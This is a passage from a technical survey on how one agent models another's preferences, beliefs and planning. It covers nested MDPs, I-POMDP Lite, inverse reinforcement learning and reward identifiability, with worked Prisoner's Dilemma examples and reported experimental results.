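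$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-4 \times 0.26}} \approx 0.74$$

After *j* itself defects, it is even more likely to cooperate, with probability 0.99, because it gains less from defecting. It now expects *i* to defect, so the immediate gain from defecting is only 1.1, compared with 1.9 when it expects *i* to cooperate. Defecting lowers *j*'s discounted future value by 2.16 in both situations.

Now suppose *j* believes that *i* cooperates half the time whatever *j* does, so *j* expects its move to have no effect on later rounds. Defecting brings 3 on average and cooperating brings 1.5, and this difference of 1.5 lowers the probability of cooperation to about 0.0025. The payoffs, the discount factor and the precision are the same as before, so a modelling agent that knew only *j*'s preferences could not tell which of these two partners it had.

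Knowing only the transition model isn't enough either. If *j* keeps its 0.9 and 0.1 but gets 6 instead of 5 for defecting alone, its probability of cooperating drops from 0.74 to about 0.21. Ho and colleagues give an everyday example. Grace wants Harold to find the food truck in the south lot without tipping off their officemate Luke, so she tells both of them that someone is giving away t-shirts there. Both men believe her, but she knows only Harold wants a t-shirt, so only he will go.

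The figure of 0.74 also depends on the precision, and would be 0.56 at precision 1 and 0.93 at precision 10. The procedure is also slightly inconsistent. In the Bellman equation, *j* chooses perfectly from the next round on, but the softmax makes its current choice noisy. If *j* expects its later choices to be as noisy as this one, the probability falls to about 0.70.

Against a *j* that cooperates with probability 0.74, defecting earns *i* an average of 3.96 this round and cooperating earns 2.22. *j*'s predicted move depends only on *j*'s own previous move, so *i*'s move doesn't affect the prediction for the next round, and the best response is to defect every time. Over more than a few rounds this would probably backfire, because a partner that keeps cooperating and getting 0 will stop believing that *i* cooperates nine times in ten. The simulation has no learning rule, so it can't represent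 that change, and it can lead to a bad plan even when it predicts the next move correctly.

### Nested MDPs

So far *j*'s expectations about *i* have been an input, but a modelling agent with no record of past play can try to derive them. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (Hoang and Low, 2013) does this with a nested MDP, for games in which every agent sees the state. The idea comes from the cognitive hierarchy, a model of how people reason in games.

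A level-0 agent treats the other agent's actions as uniformly random and plans its best response. An agent at level $k$ assumes that the other reasons at some lower level, and plans against a mixture of the policies at those levels:

$$\hat{\pi}_j^{k}(a_j \mid s) = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} p(l)\, \pi_j^{l}(a_j \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_j^{l}$ is *j*'s policy if it reasons at level $l$, and $p(l)$ is the probability that it does. Under this policy, *j* takes its best action, choosing with equal probability among ties. If *i* has no information about *j*'s level, it gives every level equal weight.

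To plan at level 3, *i* needs *j*'s policies at levels 0, 1 and 2, which depend on *i*'s own policies at levels 0 and 1. So *i* must solve five decision problems before its own, compared with 1,110 for an interactive POMDP of the same depth with ten candidate models. The saving comes partly from assuming a single known reward function for each agent and partly from full observability. If every agent sees the state, *j* has no private observations, so *i* doesn't have to track what *j* might have seen or believe as a result. Every copy of "*j* at level 1" is then the same problem, and a program can solve it once and store the answer. The time required grows as $kh|S|^2$, where $k$ is the nesting depth, $h$ the planning horizon and $|S|$ the number of states, so it is linear in both depth and horizon.

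Hoang and Low tested nested MDPs on the small soccer game that Littman introduced in 1994, with 10,000 goals in each competition. Against a hand-built opponent that followed simple rules for scoring and blocking, a level-1 nested MDP player scored 6,069 goals. A player using Nash-Q, an algorithm that learns an equilibrium strategy, scored 5,575, and one that treated its opponent as random noise scored 2,880. Against a Nash-Q opponent, the nested MDP player and another Nash-Q player did about equally well, scoring 4,955 and 4,970.

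In a second test, an autonomous car crossed an intersection shared with a human-driven car, and levels 1 and 2 both incurred lower penalties for delays and accidents than level 0. However, the human driver was a script that preferred the moves least likely to cause a crash, assuming the autonomous car moved at random. A level-0 agent reasons in a similar way, so the nested MDP was predicting a driver that nearly fitted its assumptions.

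Deriving the transition model this way can also rule out the correct model. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a level-0 *j* expects random play, the belief that made it defect above. A level-1 *i* plans against a partner that always defects, so it defects too, and the same happens at every higher level. Adding levels never produces a *j* that expects cooperation with probability 0.9 after cooperating itself, because that expectation describes a responsive partner and the recursion starts from one that doesn't respond to anything. Evidence from past play could supply that expectation.

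### I-POMDP Lite

In many problems *i* can't see the state. I-POMDP Lite keeps a belief for *i* but still predicts *j* with a nested MDP, which means assuming that *j* sees the state and takes *i* to see it as well. The belief update then becomes

$$b_i'(s') \propto O_i(o_i \mid s', a_i) \sum_{s,\, a_j} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\, \hat{\pi}_j(a_j \mid s)\, b_i(s)$$

Unlike the interactive POMDP's update, this one does not sum over models of *j* or over *j*'s observations, and it does not revise *j*'s belief. Agent *i* computes $\hat{\pi}_j$ once, before play begins. After that it needs only a probability for each physical state, and standard POMDP solvers can do the planning.

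In an earlier short version, *Intention-Aware Planning under Uncertainty for Interacting with Self-Interested, Boundedly Rational Agents*, Hoang and Low (2012) argued that it makes sense to assume the other agent sees everything when that agent has better senses, as a human might, or when *i* doesn't know how good those senses are and doesn't want to underestimate a competitor.

The 2013 experiments compared I-POMDP Lite with an approximate solver for the interactive POMDP in a zero-sum game with ten states, three actions and eight observations. Each reward figure is an average over 1,000 competitions of 40 stages, with a margin of ±1.4 to ±1.9. Both opponents reasoned at level 0, but one relied on imperfect observations and the other saw the state.

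| Player | Planning horizon | Planning time | Reward against opponent with imperfect observations | Reward against opponent that sees the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive POMDP | 2 | 177 s | 13.33 | −37.88 |
| Interactive POMDP | 3 | out of memory after 10 hours | none | none |
| I-POMDP Lite | 1 | 0.02 s | 15.22 | 15.18 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 3 | 0.45 s | 17.40 | 24.23 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 24 s | 17.43 | 24.67 |

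I-POMDP Lite's lead against the opponent with imperfect observations is surprising, because the interactive POMDP modelled that opponent correctly and I-POMDP Lite didn't. Hoang and Low attribute the lead mainly to the planning horizon. The interactive POMDP had to track 66,110 combinations of state and belief to look two steps ahead, and would have needed about 1.6 million to look three ahead. I-POMDP Lite's lead is within the margins of error when it plans one step ahead, and grows once the horizon reaches three. An exact solution of the interactive POMDP with the same horizon should do at least as well as I-POMDP Lite against an opponent that it models correctly. The experiment therefore compares what each method can do on a given computer, and doesn't show that modelling beliefs about beliefs is useless.

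In the last column, each player faces an opponent that only I-POMDP Lite models correctly. The interactive POMDP loses heavily because it underestimates what its opponent can see. It loses even with some help, since its solver needs the opponent's true initial belief among its candidates, and Hoang and Low included it. When they left that belief out, the solver gave every candidate zero probability within a few steps, and its rewards turned negative.

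I-POMDP Lite took about six and a half hours to plan 100 steps ahead in a game with 100 states and 20 observations, while the interactive POMDP couldn't finish planning two steps ahead in twelve hours.

### What later work built on it

In *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Eck and colleagues extended I-POMDP Lite to groups whose members leave and come back. Their example is a team of firefighting units that can't communicate and sometimes run out of suppressant. With $N$ agents and $l$ levels, each unit must solve $(N-1)l$ models of the others, so the number of models grows linearly with team size and doesn't explode as it does in the interactive POMDP.

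When a unit concludes that a teammate has left, it predicts that the teammate will do nothing. With one version of the planner, units reach that conclusion only after the fire fails to shrink as expected. A second version first learns in simulation how quickly suppressant runs down, and uses this to predict departures. In the largest test, with five units and three fires, the team earned an average of 103.7 with the second version, 87.5 with the first, and 56.0 when units picked a fire at random whenever they had suppressant. Units using the second version also held back suppressant 28 times as often as those using the first, apparently to save it for when a partner returned. Chandrasekaran and colleagues didn't run a full interactive POMDP for comparison. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same kind of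 problem with many more agents.

*sIPOMDPLite-Net* (Zhang and Doshi, 2022) builds the framework into a neural network. One part of the network runs value iteration for *j* and turns the action values into a softmax policy, much like the procedure at the start of this section. Softmax suits gradient-based training because it changes smoothly with the action values. The network learned from demonstrations on small grids where two robots search for gold behind doors, and Zhang and Doshi report that it also performed well on larger grids and on maps of real buildings. Because the demonstrations came from an I-POMDP Lite planner, success at copying them is evidence that a network can learn the framework's solutions, but little evidence of how well the framework predicts agents that work differently.

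### When the shortcut loses nothing

A partial simulation gives exact predictions of *j* if *j* sees the state, *j* plans the way *i* assumes, and the response probabilities *i* has stored match the ones *j* uses in the situations *i* cares about. How *j* arrived at those probabilities doesn't matter. *j* may have reasoned about *i* ten levels deep to reach a response probability of 0.9 after *j* cooperates, but its planner uses only the resulting probability.

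Agent *i* can often do without an exact prediction. What matters to it is the reward it gives up by planning against $\hat{\pi}_j$ when *j* really follows $\pi_j$:

$$L = U_i(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_j), \pi_j) - U_i(\mathrm{BR}(\hat{\pi}_j), \pi_j)$$

BR is *i*'s best response, and $U_i$ is the total that *i* expects when it plays that response against *j*'s real policy. *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) uses this difference to decide which models of another agent are worth keeping. If two models produce the same behaviour, or if mistaking one for the other doesn't lower *i*'s expected total, *i* needs only one of them.

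Pynadath and Marsella use the example of a school bully who wonders how the teacher will punish him. The teacher cares to different degrees about the bully, his victim and an onlooker, and dividing those weights into steps of 0.1 gives 66 possible teachers. They also varied what the bully cares about, which gave 66 types of bully. Each type had to distinguish only four or five kinds of teacher behaviour, and only two to four if he ignored mistakes that would not leave him worse off. For seven types, one model of the teacher was enough if they accepted a 10% loss, but another type still needed four models at a 25% loss. How much detail *i* needs about *j* therefore depends on what *i* wants as well as on *j*.

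The two partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma example illustrate this. One cooperates with probability 0.74 and the other with probability 0.0025, and *i*'s best response to either prediction is to defect. If *i* can only cooperate or defect, confusing the two partners does not lower its payoff. But if *i* could also sit out a round for a guaranteed payoff of 2, it would need to know *j*'s transition model. Defecting brings an average of 3.96 against the first partner and only 1.01 against the second, so *i* should play against the first and sit out against the second.

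Hoang and Low proved a general limit on *i*'s loss, which grows at most in proportion to the largest error in any predicted probability. But in the ten-state game above, the constant of proportionality is about 55,000 times the largest single-stage reward, while the best and worst possible totals differ by only about 40 times that reward. The limit is therefore informative only if every predicted probability is accurate to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

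### When it goes wrong

The assumption that *j* sees the state fails whenever *j* is wrong or unsure about the state. If we simulated Harold using the truck's real position, we would predict that he walks to the south lot, but he will walk north.

In the two-agent tiger game, I-POMDP Lite assumes that *j* can see the tiger, so it predicts that *j* will open the prize door in every round. Each opening would make *i*'s earlier growls useless, so *i* concludes that it will never have more than one useful growl to go on. Opening a door after one growl has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, compared with −1 for listening, so *i* listens forever. But the real *j* doesn't know where the tiger is either, and starts by listening too. The tiger therefore stays where it is, and two growls from the same side would have been enough to give *i* a positive expected payoff from opening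 the other door. Overestimating what *j* can see was a sensible precaution in Hoang and Low's zero-sum game, but here it stops *i* from ever opening a door.

Hoang and Low's theorem indicates when to expect this. Suppose *j* is at least $1 - \epsilon$ sure of the true state, and each action leads to one outcome and each state produces one observation with probability at least $1 - \epsilon/2$. Then treating a level-0 *j* as if it sees the state will change its action values by at most an amount proportional to $\epsilon$ times the range of payoffs. A robot with accurate sensors in a predictable factory might satisfy these conditions with a small $\epsilon$. In the tiger game, the tiger's random move alone raises $\epsilon$ to 1, and the payoffs range from −100 to 10. For higher levels of reasoning, Hoang and Low offer only a conjecture.

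A wrong assumption about *j*'s planner can make predictions just as inaccurate. Here is the partner that expects 0.9 after cooperating and 0.1 after defecting, with different planning horizons but the same preferences and precision of 4. In each case *j* currently expects *i* to cooperate with probability 0.9.

| *j*'s planning horizon | Value of cooperating minus value of defecting | Probability that *j* cooperates |
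|---|---|---|
| 1 round | −1.90 | 0.0005 |
| 2 rounds | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 rounds or more | 0.26 | 0.74 |

A *j* that looks one round ahead sees only the immediate gain from defecting. With two rounds, it sees that defecting now would spoil a profitable defection in the last round. With three or more, it also sees that it could repair the damage by cooperating, so it expects to lose less by defecting. A simulation that gave *j* an unlimited horizon would be badly wrong about the *j* that looks only one round ahead. Lowering the precision to 1 would soften the prediction to 0.56, but the real probability would still be close to zero. Softmax allows for occasional mistakes, but it doesn't correct a planner that makes the same mistake every time.

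Finally, *j* may reason about *i* in a way that stored numbers can't capture, as when a public change in *i*'s payoffs makes the stored response probabilities out of date. The same problem can affect *j*'s preferences. In the framework of *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (2021), an agent has a physical goal, such as reaching a landmark, and a social goal, such as helping or hindering someone else. With *j* as the agent, its reward in each step is

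$$R_j = r(g_j) + \xi_j(g_j, \tilde{g}_i, \tilde{\xi}_i) - c(a_j)$$

The first term is the reward from *j*'s own physical goal $g_j$, and the last is the cost of its action. The middle term is the social part, which depends on *j*'s estimates of *i*'s goal, $\tilde{g}_i$, and of *i*'s attitude to others, $\tilde{\xi}_i$. Suppose *j* wants to help *i*, and *i* visibly turns from one landmark towards another. The real *j* will follow, but a simulation with a fixed reward function will still predict that *j* goes to the first landmark. Agent *i* could fix this by storing *j*'s reward as a function of *i*'s own goal. The problem is harder if *j* helps only those who it thinks would help it in return, because *j*'s reward then depends on its estimate of *i*'s attitude, which may in turn depend on what *i* thinks of *j*. Agent *i* then needs at least some of the nesting that the partial simulation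 left out.

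## Inferring the preferences and transition model from behaviour

A modelling agent can rarely read another agent's preferences and transition model directly. It usually has only a record of what the other agent did in various situations, and must work backwards to preferences and beliefs that would have produced those choices. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning. Inverse reinforcement learning, the machine learning version that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, usually infers only the reward function. Economists use a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the last two methods and shows that they lead to the same softmax formula.

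One of their examples is Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been high and has varied so little that past data can't directly show what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated how they would behave under other rates. A modelling agent in a game also needs to predict behaviour under conditions it hasn't observed.

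### Weighing candidates by Bayes' rule

Agent *i* starts with a list of candidates for *j*, each consisting of a reward function $R$ and a transition model $T$, and gives each one a prior probability. It solves each candidate's decision problem to get a softmax policy, just as it would to make a prediction. When *j* takes action $a_j$ in state $s$, *i* multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that this candidate would have taken that action:

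$$\Pr(R, T \mid s, a_j) \propto \Pr(R, T)\, \hat{\pi}_j(a_j \mid s; R, T)$$

It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Take the two partners from the Prisoner's Dilemma example, one that believes *i* responds to its moves and one that doesn't. Suppose *i* considers them equally likely, and *j* defects in the opening round. The responsive-partner belief gives that defection a probability of 0.26 (if *j* starts out expecting *i* to cooperate nine times in ten), and the unresponsive-partner belief gives it 0.9975. The new probability of the first candidate is

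$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.26}{0.5 \times 0.26 + 0.5 \times 0.9975} \approx 0.21$$

so even odds have become about 21 to 79. The next round can settle the question.

| What *j* believes about *i* | Before play | After one defection | After a defection, then cooperation | After two defections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *i* responds to *j*'s moves | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.004 |
| *i* does not respond | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.996 |

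The second move is far more informative than the first, because after a defection only the first candidate has a reason to win back *i*'s trust.

These figures depend on the precision that *i* assumes. At precision 1 instead of 4, the first defection would move the odds only to about 35 to 65. Under softmax choice, the first candidate's probability always stays above zero, but if *i* assumed that *j* always takes its best action, a single defection would reduce that probability to zero and no later cooperation could raise it.

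Noise in *j*'s choices also helps us infer how strongly it prefers one action to another. If *j* cooperates 74% of the time, cooperating is worth about 0.26 more to it than defecting, since $\ln(0.74/0.26)/4 \approx 0.26$. If it always defects, we can infer that it prefers defecting, but not by how much. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes deterministic agents from its results for this reason. Economists interpret the noise differently. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the agent always takes its best action, but its choices look random because the observer can't see everything that affects them.

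### Reusing the modelling agent's own machinery

In larger games, listing candidates and solving a decision problem for each soon takes too long. One shortcut is for *i* to reuse its own planner, which turns the simulation theory of mind into an algorithm. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early version for neural networks, called Self Other-Modeling.

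Their agent has a network that takes in the state, its own goal and a guess at the other agent's goal, and outputs a probability for each action. To work out what *j* wants, *i* runs a second copy of the network from *j*'s position on the board, with the goals swapped. It then adjusts the guessed goal by gradient descent to make the action *j* actually took more probable, keeping the network's weights fixed. *i* uses its own true goal as *j*'s guess at *i*'s goal, which avoids another level of nesting by assuming that *j* already knows what *i* wants.

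Raileanu and colleagues tested this in three small grid games. In the first, two agents each have a secret colour and share a reward. The reward rises with the square of the number of coins they collect in each agent's colour and falls with the square of the number they collect in a third colour. The three baselines were an agent with no model of its partner, one that predicted the partner's next action as an extra output of its own network, and one that used a separate network for that prediction. The two agents that made predictions predicted the partner's next action correctly about half the time, yet they collected as many coins of the third colour as of the partner's colour. The agent that inferred a goal collected clearly more of the partner's colour, and an agent that knew the partner's true goal did better still.

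In the second game, two agents raced to collect ingredients for overlapping recipes. The goal-inferring agent won about 75–80% of its games against the baselines, which won about 15–20%, but it lost heavily to an agent that knew its opponent's recipe. In the third game, one agent had to hold a door open while the other walked through. The goal-inferring agent's advantage was smaller here, partly because an agent can only recognise a role in others after learning to play that role itself. Across the three games, the agent had inferred the right goal by the end of roughly 60–80% of episodes.

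These results show that a predictor built around goals has an advantage, but the conditions were favourable. The agents saw the whole board, trained in the same games, and guessed goals from a short list. The method also cannot represent a partner with mistaken beliefs about how the game works.

Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, in *EMOTE* (2024), dropped the list of goals. Their idea is that someone who loves chocolate can understand another person's love of liquorice by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate. A first network changes *j*'s view of the game into an imagined one, and *i*'s own value function then evaluates the imagined view. Training pushes the first network to make *i*'s preferred action match what *j* really did, while changing the view as little as possible. Once the match is good, *i* treats its own values in the imagined state as *j*'s values in the real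 one, and gets *j*'s reward by rearranging the Bellman equation:

$$\hat{R}_j(s, a) = \hat{Q}_j(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}_j(s', a')$$

In one test, a learning agent collected red pellets while two pretrained agents collected pellets of other colours. It could also eat their pellets, but its training reward included their inferred rewards, which discouraged this. An agent that ignored the others ate an average of 2.38 pellets belonging to the first and 1.66 belonging to the second. With the image-based version of EMOTE, the averages fell to 1.75 and 1.08, the same as with a hand-written rule that swapped the colours. Two of the three older inverse reinforcement learning methods came within the margins of error of this result, with averages of 1.87 and 1.33 for one and 1.90 and 1.26 for the other. EMOTE's advantage was clearer in the rewards it inferred, which were on the same scale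 as the learner's own and fairly consistent when the layout changed.

Senadeera and colleagues say that EMOTE infers a unique reward function, but the uniqueness comes from assuming that the two agents are "analogous", meaning that everything one values has a counterpart that the other values about equally. If *j* explores for its own sake while *i* only collects things, *j*'s exploring may have no suitable counterpart. EMOTE would then oversimplify the goals of a *j* whose goals are more varied than *i*'s.

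In *Episodic Future Thinking Mechanism for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Lee and Kwon used a driving simulation with 21 vehicles to measure the damage done when an agent wrongly assumes that others are like it. Each driver had a "character", the weights it gave to three parts of its reward, so some drivers cared more about speed and others more about safety. Lee and Kwon first trained a single policy that takes a character as an input. Their agent watches another driver and searches for the character that makes the driver's actions most probable under this policy. It then predicts what the drivers around it will do next, simulates the road after they have moved, and chooses its own action for that future scene.

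They compared this agent with one that skipped the inference and assumed that everyone shared its own character. When all drivers did share one character, both agents earned an average reward of 2,899. With five different characters, the agent that made the inference earned 3,051 and the one that skipped it earned 2,629. Whenever characters differed, the agent that skipped the inference simulated other drivers with the wrong preferences, and it did worse than an agent that didn't simulate anyone.

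The inference stayed accurate under moderate noise. Observations ranged from −1 to 1, and the inferred characters were still 92% accurate when the added noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, though accuracy fell to about 70% at 0.3. Rewards did not fall much as long as accuracy stayed near 90%. However, only one vehicle used the method and the others followed fixed policies, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when drivers learn or try to predict each other.

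All three of these methods require someone to point out the other agent. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that tries to work without this. The system receives only a sequence of scenes, without labels for who acted or what the actions were. It assumes that an agent caused each change and tries to predict each scene from the last, using copies of a trained agent's networks for perceiving the state, predicting the effects of actions and valuing the results. Penalties keep the copies close to the original weights, much as a prior would. If something in the scene moves in a way that no slight variation of the original agent would produce, the system can't predict well by modelling it as the agent, so it treats it as background.

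Kuhn and colleagues trained the original agent to collect food on a 15×15 grid. The system then watched a different agent head for the lower-left edge while a decoy wandered at random. When the system played the edge game itself, after 35 episodes it performed far better than a random walk and close to the level of the agent it had watched. It had therefore learned from that agent rather than the decoy, although the original agent had been trained on a different task.

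This is an early result, averaged over five runs with one decoy and one real agent whose design matched the original's. This method is the only one of the four that tries to reconstruct both the other agent's values and its transition model. But the test scored only imitation, and a system with a wrong transition model can still imitate well if errors in its values compensate.

### When different minds produce the same behaviour

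Such compensation is possible even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the worked example, both candidates had the same preferences, so a defection could only be evidence about *j*'s beliefs. A third candidate might believe *i* responds but dislike cooperating. Mutual cooperation is worth 0.62 to it instead of 3, and cooperating alone is worth −3.38 instead of 0. I chose these payoffs so that defecting beats cooperating by 1.5, whatever this candidate did in the last round. The margin is the same for the candidate that has standard payoffs and thinks *i* doesn't respond. Both therefore defect with probability 0.9975 in every round, so watching *j* will never change *i*'s relative confidence in the two.

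A bonus of 2 for each cooperation wouldn't separate the two candidates either, because both would then cooperate with probability 0.88. Convincing *j* that *i* responds to its moves would separate them. The candidate with standard payoffs would become the responsive partner described earlier and cooperate with probability 0.74 or more. The candidate that dislikes cooperating already believed that *i* responds, so it would continue to defect. If *i* has settled on the wrong candidate, it may give up on a partner that only needed reassurance, or waste effort reassuring one that doesn't want to cooperate.

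Knowing *j*'s transition model would remove this ambiguity but leave another. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, many rewards still fit the same behaviour, because one can choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and replace the reward with

$$R'(s, a) = R(s, a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, \Phi(s')$$

*j* then receives a bonus on arriving in each state and loses, when it acts, the discounted bonus that the action is expected to bring. These cancel out over time, so *j* behaves the same way under both rewards, and more data can't distinguish them. But the cancellation depends on $T$ and $\gamma$, so if *j*'s beliefs or discount factor change, the two rewards may give different predictions.

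Knowing an agent's reward isn't enough to predict its choices. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows what the system is trying to maximise and that it correctly predicts the effects of its choices in its usual environment. Now patients start to take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the earlier data perfectly. Under one, the system would expect the first treatment to succeed 20% of the time and the second 80%, so it would choose the second. Under the other, it would expect the first to succeed 80% of the time and the second 40%, so it would choose the first.

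They also prove that an observer can sometimes rule out certain choices. This is easier when the new condition was already common in the old data, because the possible internal models can then differ less. This suggests that a modelling agent should give a range of predictions when the evidence doesn't support a single one.

### Separating preferences from planning

So far every candidate has used the same planner. If *j* has standard payoffs and believes that *i* responds, but looks only one round ahead, it also defects almost every time. If *i* assumes that *j* plans further ahead, *i* will wrongly attribute the defection to *j*'s preferences or beliefs instead of its short-sightedness.

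Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as any function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all of an agent's biases. They show that if the planner can be any such function, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because one possible planner outputs the observed policy whatever reward function it is given.

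Nobody would believe in such a planner, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help. They describe three degenerate explanations for any observed policy:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces this policy.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 otherwise, and takes whichever action pays most right now.
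- The agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, and takes whichever action pays least.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the policy, and these contain little else, so they are among the shortest possible. An explanation that people would find reasonable has to include more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their argument that reasonable explanations are longer is informal. They prove that every explanation has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the agent has the opposite preferences but plans as if they were reversed.

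How much this matters depends on what *i* wants the answer for. The mirror image makes the same predictions as the original, as long as *i* also reverses the sign of any change in payoffs. It is a problem only if *i* wants to help *j*, because the two explanations imply opposite ways of helping. The explanation in which *j* wants nothing is bad for prediction as well as for helping, because it implies that no change in payoffs would ever affect *j*'s behaviour, and so in effect turns the simulation back into an imitator.

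People infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a sensible preference or a reasonable plan, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. A modelling agent also needs assumptions like these to infer another agent's preferences.

### Assumptions, known tasks and probes

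The usual assumption is that *j* is approximately rational, which in practice means softmax choice. This rules out the degenerate explanations, but the inference is then only as good as the assumption. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that small errors do limited harm. If a reward close to *j*'s true one explains *j*'s behaviour, using the inferred reward in a new environment adds a loss no greater than *j*'s own suboptimality, on top of the usual estimation error. A wrong precision also does little harm, because it only rescales the reward. Systematic errors can do more harm. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work showing that the inference can be very sensitive to a wrong model of behaviour. Such an error arises, for example, when *j* looks one round ahead.

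Another option is to learn *j*'s beliefs first, in tasks where its goal is obvious. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) did this for people with mistaken ideas about physics. Its algorithm takes the reward as known and searches for the transition model under which the person's actions would be close to optimal. It can then use that model to infer what the person wants in a new task.

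A single task is not enough to infer someone's transition model, because if they are steering towards a target, their actions also fit a model in which every action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks that had to share one transition model, and in some experiments also restricted the model to outcomes that were possible in reality. In simulations on a grid, the learned model became more accurate as they added tasks. With this model, a standard algorithm recovered accurate rewards from users with wrong beliefs, but it failed when it assumed that the users' beliefs were correct. Estimating rewards and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

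They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. A program then used this inferred version of the game to work out where each player expected the craft to go next, and chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. Players with this help landed successfully significantly more often, and their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. The improvement is only indirect evidence that the algorithm found the players' real beliefs, since the assistance also slowed the craft by 30%, which would probably help anyone.

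In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *i* could similarly watch *j* play for stakes that *i* is confident *j* cares about, infer what *j* expects of its partner, and use those expectations when the stakes are less clear. This works only if *j* expects the same of *i* as it did of its earlier partner.

Observing an agent in varied environments also helps us infer its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of transition rules determines the reward, except for its scale and an added constant. But this result requires the agent to plan optimally. If we don't know how the agent plans, observing it in more environments may never determine its reward.

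A modelling agent that takes part in the game can also create the variation it needs. To tell whether *j* doubts *i* or dislikes cooperating, *i* could publicly commit to copying *j*'s last move nine times in ten and see whether *j* starts to cooperate. But *i* gives up 2 points each time it rewards *j*'s cooperation by cooperating instead of defecting. The commitment also changes the beliefs *i* is trying to measure. And if *j* realises it is being tested, it may cooperate only until the test is over.

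### What the inference costs

A partial simulation looks cheap if one counts only the final prediction, which takes a single decision problem for *j*. Inference takes many. According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep of value iteration needs on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. With 5 actions and 1,000 states, that is 5 million. At a discount factor of 0.9, it takes about 66 sweeps to reduce the error to a thousandth of its starting size, so one candidate costs about 330 million operations. (Policy iteration, the main alternative, needs fewer rounds, but each takes on the order of $|S|^3$ operations, or a billion here.)

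Now suppose *i* is unsure of both response probabilities in *j*'s transition model and considers ten values for each, which makes 100 candidates. Adding ten possible values for one of *j*'s payoffs raises the number to 1,000 and the computation to 330 billion operations. This is nearly as many decision problems as the 1,110 in the depth-3 nested simulation with ten candidates per level. Partial simulation still has the advantage, because each of its problems is an ordinary MDP, which is much easier to solve than a POMDP, and because a nested simulation that considered 1,000 candidates at every level would have about a billion problems to solve. But the reduction in computation is smaller than one would expect from comparing single predictions.

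Some methods need less computation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) first fits a model of *j*'s behaviour, as an imitator would, and then recovers a reward by solving a linear equation, which avoids solving a new planning problem for every guess at the reward. The method still assumes softmax choice, so if *j* chooses in some other way, the reward it recovers may not be *j*'s real one.

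Reusing a trained policy moves most of the computation to an earlier stage. Lee and Kwon's agent doesn't solve any decision problems while it watches, but someone has to train a policy that covers every character first. Inferring one driver's character then took about 500 rounds of adjustment over a record of 1,000 time steps, or about 500,000 evaluations of the policy. Shorter records required more rounds. Self Other-Modeling usually makes ten adjustments after every move, and Raileanu and colleagues list its longer training time as a limitation. They found that the first few adjustments helped most. In the coin game, going from one adjustment to five improved performance by 6.9%, while going from ten to twenty improved it by less than 0.45%.

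In a long game against a *j* that doesn't change, the computation needed for inference matters less, because *i* can solve every candidate once and store the policies. Each new observation then takes only one multiplication per candidate. If *j* revises its transition model as it plays, the stored policies go out of date, and *i* has to solve the candidates again or give each one a learning rule.

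## Simulating the other agent's next learning step

When *j* learns, agent *i* can keep its simulation up to date by running *j*'s learning rule along with the planner. The simulation then predicts what *j* will do next and how *j* will have changed after seeing *i*'s response.

### A partner that counts responses

Suppose *j* plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used so far and a discount factor of 0.9. It keeps two tallies, one of what *i* does in the round after *j* cooperates and one of what *i* does in the round after *j* defects. Each tally starts with one imaginary cooperation and one imaginary defection, so *j* begins with even odds. If *i* then answers cooperation with cooperation $n$ times, and defection with defection $n$ times, *j* estimates the chance that *i* cooperates as

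$$p = \frac{1+n}{2+n} \;\text{ after } j \text{ cooperates,} \qquad q = \frac{1}{2+n} \;\text{ after } j \text{ defects.}$$

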